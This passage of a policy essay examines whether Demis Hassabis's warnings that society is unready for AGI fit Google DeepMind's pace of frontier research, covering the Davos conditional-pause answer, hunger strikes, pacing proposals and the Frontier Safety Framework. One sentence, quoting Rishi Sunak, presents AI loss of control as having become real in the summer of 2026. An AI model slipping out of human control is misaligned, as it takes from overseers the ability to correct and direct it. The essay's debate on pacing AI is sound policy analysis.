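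In 2023, Hassabis replied that the race still had only a few leading participants, who all knew each other. A small group can agree on rules more easily than a large one. Three years later he wrote that the field was "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race", which suggests that knowing each other had not been enough to restrain the competition.

### AGI as the cavalry

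Hassabis told Perrigo in 2025 that he would be very worried about society if he didn't know that something as transformative as AI was coming. "It's almost like the cavalry," he said. "I think we need the cavalry today." He hoped AI might help cure all diseases within ten years or so, and doubted that countries would act together on climate change quickly enough to matter. If he is right, delaying AGI would also harm people, and the benefits may outweigh the harm of AGI arriving early.

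This defence has to show that delaying AGI would lead to more deaths than it prevents. Suppose, using invented numbers again, that AGI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and that a disaster caused by unready AGI would kill 1 billion people. A one-year delay would allow 10 million deaths, so it would save lives overall only if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. Hassabis says that nobody can yet quantify the risk, so he can't show that the reduction would be smaller than this, and his critics can't show that it would be larger.

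A person can take the harm of delay very seriously and still want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalled that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used the time well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

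Specialised systems like AlphaFold may also be able to provide some of the medical benefits without AGI. At Davos, Hassabis said the industry was not giving enough weight to such work, which weakens the case that its overall speed is medically necessary. He could answer that the hardest scientific problems need a system that can form new hypotheses, and that only AGI would do this reliably.

He wants AI partly because countries have failed to cooperate on climate change, and he told Axios that the same failure is a bad sign for AI rules. He therefore expects AI to make up for a lack of cooperation, but by his own account the world can't introduce it safely without cooperating.

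The cavalry defence also conflicts with the claim that others would build AGI anyway. If Google's work hardly changes when AGI arrives, it also hardly changes when the cures that depend on AGI arrive. Google could resolve the conflict by arguing that it would use AGI for medicine more than its rivals would, but that argument is about how Google would use AGI and doesn't justify reaching it quickly.

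### Releasing models gradually

Hassabis said in May 2026 that agents would be a practice run for AGI, and he has welcomed the public's access to systems only slightly behind the best. These remarks suggest another defence, that people may become ready for powerful AI only by using one system after another. A company that keeps releasing systems would then be helping society to prepare.

This is a good argument against developing AGI in secret and revealing it all at once, but a poor argument for developing it quickly. Suppose there are ten noticeable steps between today's models and AGI. If they take five years, society has six months to adjust to each one, but only three months if Google and its rivals cover them in half the time. The steps are the same size in both cases, and the slower schedule gives people more time to learn from each.

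A defender might reply that people prepare only when something alarms them, so slower progress would just postpone the alarm. The events of 2026 partly support this. Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister who advises Anthropic, said that loss of control had sounded to him like science fiction in 2023 and that "this summer shows it no longer is", according to NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026). But that summer's events included attacks on real companies. An alarm also helps society only if there is enough time left to act on it.

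### From the "Avengers" to the hunger strike

Hassabis has talked about slowing down since at least 2022, and at first he imagined a pause just before AGI. In the March 2022 episode of *DeepMind: The Podcast*, Fry asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to pause at any point, and he answered, "Potentially." He imagined that in the "gray zone" before AGI, developers would stop improving their systems' performance and study them in minute detail, perhaps proving mathematically what they could and could not do. He wanted the world's best scientists to gather for this work, like "Avengers assembled". He had already told the mathematician Terence Tao that it was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

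Hassabis named a few signs that the grey zone had begun, such as an AI system having a truly original idea, producing a new scientific theory that held up, or choosing its own problem to solve. Commenters on the published excerpts pointed out that these signs might not appear before AGI, or might appear too late for a pause to be useful. One asked why he would wait for them before recruiting the scientists if the work was so urgent. Another asked how much power he had inside Google, a question that became more relevant after August 2026.

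People could also disagree about whether a system has shown these signs. In September 2026 Alberto wrote of AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had posed that problem long before, so even a correct solution would not clearly count as a new theory or as a problem the system chose. If a pause requires everyone to agree that a system has been original, it could be delayed for a long time.

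In 2025 Hassabis thought it was too early to pause. Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society* reported in its headline that he claimed current systems "don't" warrant a pause. In the quotation itself, from an interview with *Wired*, he said only "I don't think today's systems are posing any sort of existential risk". The headline's inference is reasonable, and it fits his 2022 view that the time to pause is when AGI is near. But the quotation is about human extinction, so we can't infer from it whether he thought a slower pace would help workers or governments.

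Protesters disagreed with him. On 30 June 2025 several dozen supporters of PauseAI, the group behind the later letter from British parliamentarians, gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and held a mock trial of the company. They accused it of breaking its promises about safety testing when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and wanted it to explain what outsiders had tested. Google could have met these demands for disclosure without slowing its research.

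In September Michael Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a hunger strike outside the same office, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Guido Reichstadter had started one outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco a few days before. Trazzi asked Hassabis to say publicly that Google DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers agreed to do the same. He ended his strike after about a week for health reasons, and Sheremet continued for about another week.

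Trazzi demanded that Google promise to stop if everyone else did. The usual defences against stopping don't apply to that promise, because Google would neither give a rival the lead nor be stopping alone to no effect. Google would have given up very little by making it, unless it wanted to keep going after everyone else had stopped.

### The conditional pause at Davos

In January 2026, Hassabis came close to giving the answer Trazzi wanted. Just before Davos, he spoke to Semafor about the shortages of memory chips and other constraints on AI. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* quotes him as saying "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". He said there was a lot to work out before AGI and not much time.

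At Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. This would let regulation catch up and "give society time to adjust". "I think so," he answered, according to an extract from Robert Wright's newsletter reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He then described his old dream of an international collaboration like CERN, in which philosophers, economists and social scientists would join technologists for the last steps to AGI.

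This is his clearest support for slowing down for society's sake. The pause he described in 2022 was meant to let scientists study the systems, whereas Chang's question included regulation and social adjustment. He also wanted the "slightly slower pace" for society's sake.

Wright pointed out that the answer was "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expected all the other companies to agree. Hassabis added that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". The answer was also weaker than what Trazzi had asked for, because Hassabis said he would advocate a pause but did not say that Google DeepMind would join one. An opinion in an interview doesn't bind a company, and it leaves open who would have to stop, for how long and how anyone would check.

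Wright is right that Hassabis took no risk by answering as he did, but the answer could still be useful. If the head of each laboratory made the same conditional promise in writing, the only remaining step would be to establish that the conditions had been met. Because the answer carried so little risk, it is also harder to explain why Google has not made it a commitment.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

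Proposals to slow down became much more common in the summer of 2026. On 9 July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to get ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group wanted slower research, more openness from the laboratories, and power spread more widely among companies and countries. Its proposal makes readiness a condition for development much more plainly than anything Hassabis has said, although it concerns superintelligence and he was talking about AGI.

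Five days later, in his essay on standards, Hassabis wrote that people could solve the technical risks "only if we give ourselves the time and space", and that neither the field nor society was doing so. He proposed a milder remedy, in which the standards body could tighten its approach if the situation became serious enough, possibly by coordinating a slowdown "if deemed necessary". Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* described this as potentially a "mandated pause", but the essay doesn't use that phrase or say that the body could compel anyone to slow down.

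On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. One comment published with the statement described AI as progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for", almost repeating Hassabis's remark of the year before.

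Amodei went further on 12 September. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working permanently inside each laboratory, common standards and limits on unchecked progress among developers in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. He distinguished pacing from halting, since developers would keep training models but take enough time to align and protect them, and evaluators would confirm that they had.

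Hassabis backed him the same day. He wrote that the essay's details needed work but that it "points towards the right path forward", and that this was also why he had proposed a standards body. Hassabis was endorsing a slowdown that would start soon and did not require every country to join first, but he made no commitment on Google's behalf. Anthropic had already promised to carry out the first step alone, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Hassabis no longer had the authority to make that promise for Google by himself, though he could have said whether he wanted the company to make it.

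Others thought pacing did not go far enough. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, and called for a treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to The Tribune's *Direction is correct*. Sunak supported Amodei but considered the speed of frontier research "too important to be left to the labs". Hassabis's standards body would begin with voluntary testing before release, which Sunak said had been right for 2023 but was no longer enough.

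Alberto reported that Trump had rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China had dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook". These reactions support Hassabis's claim that international cooperation is hard to get, but they don't explain why an American company would wait for China before admitting evaluators.

### Whether Google has published a trigger

To set a trigger for slowing down, Google would have to specify what it would observe and what it would then do. The thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework lead to closer study, stronger safeguards or a delayed release, but researchers can start on a model's successor while that model is held back.

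The February 2025 version of the framework did mention that the company might put further development of a model on hold if available protections were not good enough. This step was optional, and it applied to a dangerous model, not to the laboratory's overall pace. It also depended on Google's own safeguards. Nothing in the framework requires Google to slow down because governments have no rules or economists have no plan.

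Hassabis's other statements are no more exact. The "grey zone" he described in 2022 has no agreed boundary, and "if deemed necessary" leaves the decision to a body that does not exist. Google does not appear to have published any measurable condition under which it would slow its frontier research, alone or with others. A short public rule would be enough to change this, such as a promise to stop training larger models within 30 days if named rivals did the same and independent inspectors confirmed it.

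### Three hypothetical cases

What Google must do to be consistent depends on whether the warning means that AGI should wait, that other people should hurry to prepare, or only that society is not ready now.

| Case | "AGI should wait" | "Others should hurry" | "Society is unready now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rival agrees to stop | Google stops too, until society is ready | Google may continue, but a stop would give others the time they need | No action follows |
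| Google leads by two years | Google waits, for up to two years without losing first place | Google tells governments how close it is and helps them prepare | No action follows |
| AGI is near and readiness has not improved | Google stops and asks others to stop, even if one may overtake it | Calls to hurry have failed, so Google asks for more time | No action follows, though the warning still applies |

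If every rival agreed to stop, Google could no longer argue that others would build AGI anyway or that pausing alone is futile. Its only remaining reasons to continue would be the benefits of AGI and perhaps the danger of improving chips. Hassabis's "I think so" at Davos suggests that he would not find these sufficient. Someone who merely wanted others to hurry could still refuse to stop, but it would be strange to turn down more time after telling governments they had too little.

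A two-year lead is a better test of sincerity, because Google could slow down without anybody's permission. In the earlier example, if the rival is 24 months behind, a twelve-month pause by Google would delay AGI by the full twelve months. If Hassabis thinks AGI should wait, Google would have to give up some of its lead by pausing. In practice, though, a developer can't be sure how far ahead it is, and someone could steal its model during the pause. Hassabis has said what he might do if all his rivals stopped, but has been much less specific about what he would do with a long lead.

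In the last case, calling for faster preparation eventually amounts to much the same thing as calling for AGI to be delayed. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that preparation would take five years at the normal pace and four if everybody hurried, while AGI is three years away. Even with hurrying, society would be a year short. Someone who wanted people to hurry because unreadiness is dangerous would then have the same reason to want AGI delayed by a year. This case is the closest to the position Hassabis described in 2026, when he expected AGI within a few years and wrote that society was not giving itself enough time. His support for pacing in September is what one would expect given that position, but Google has not said how it would pace its own work.
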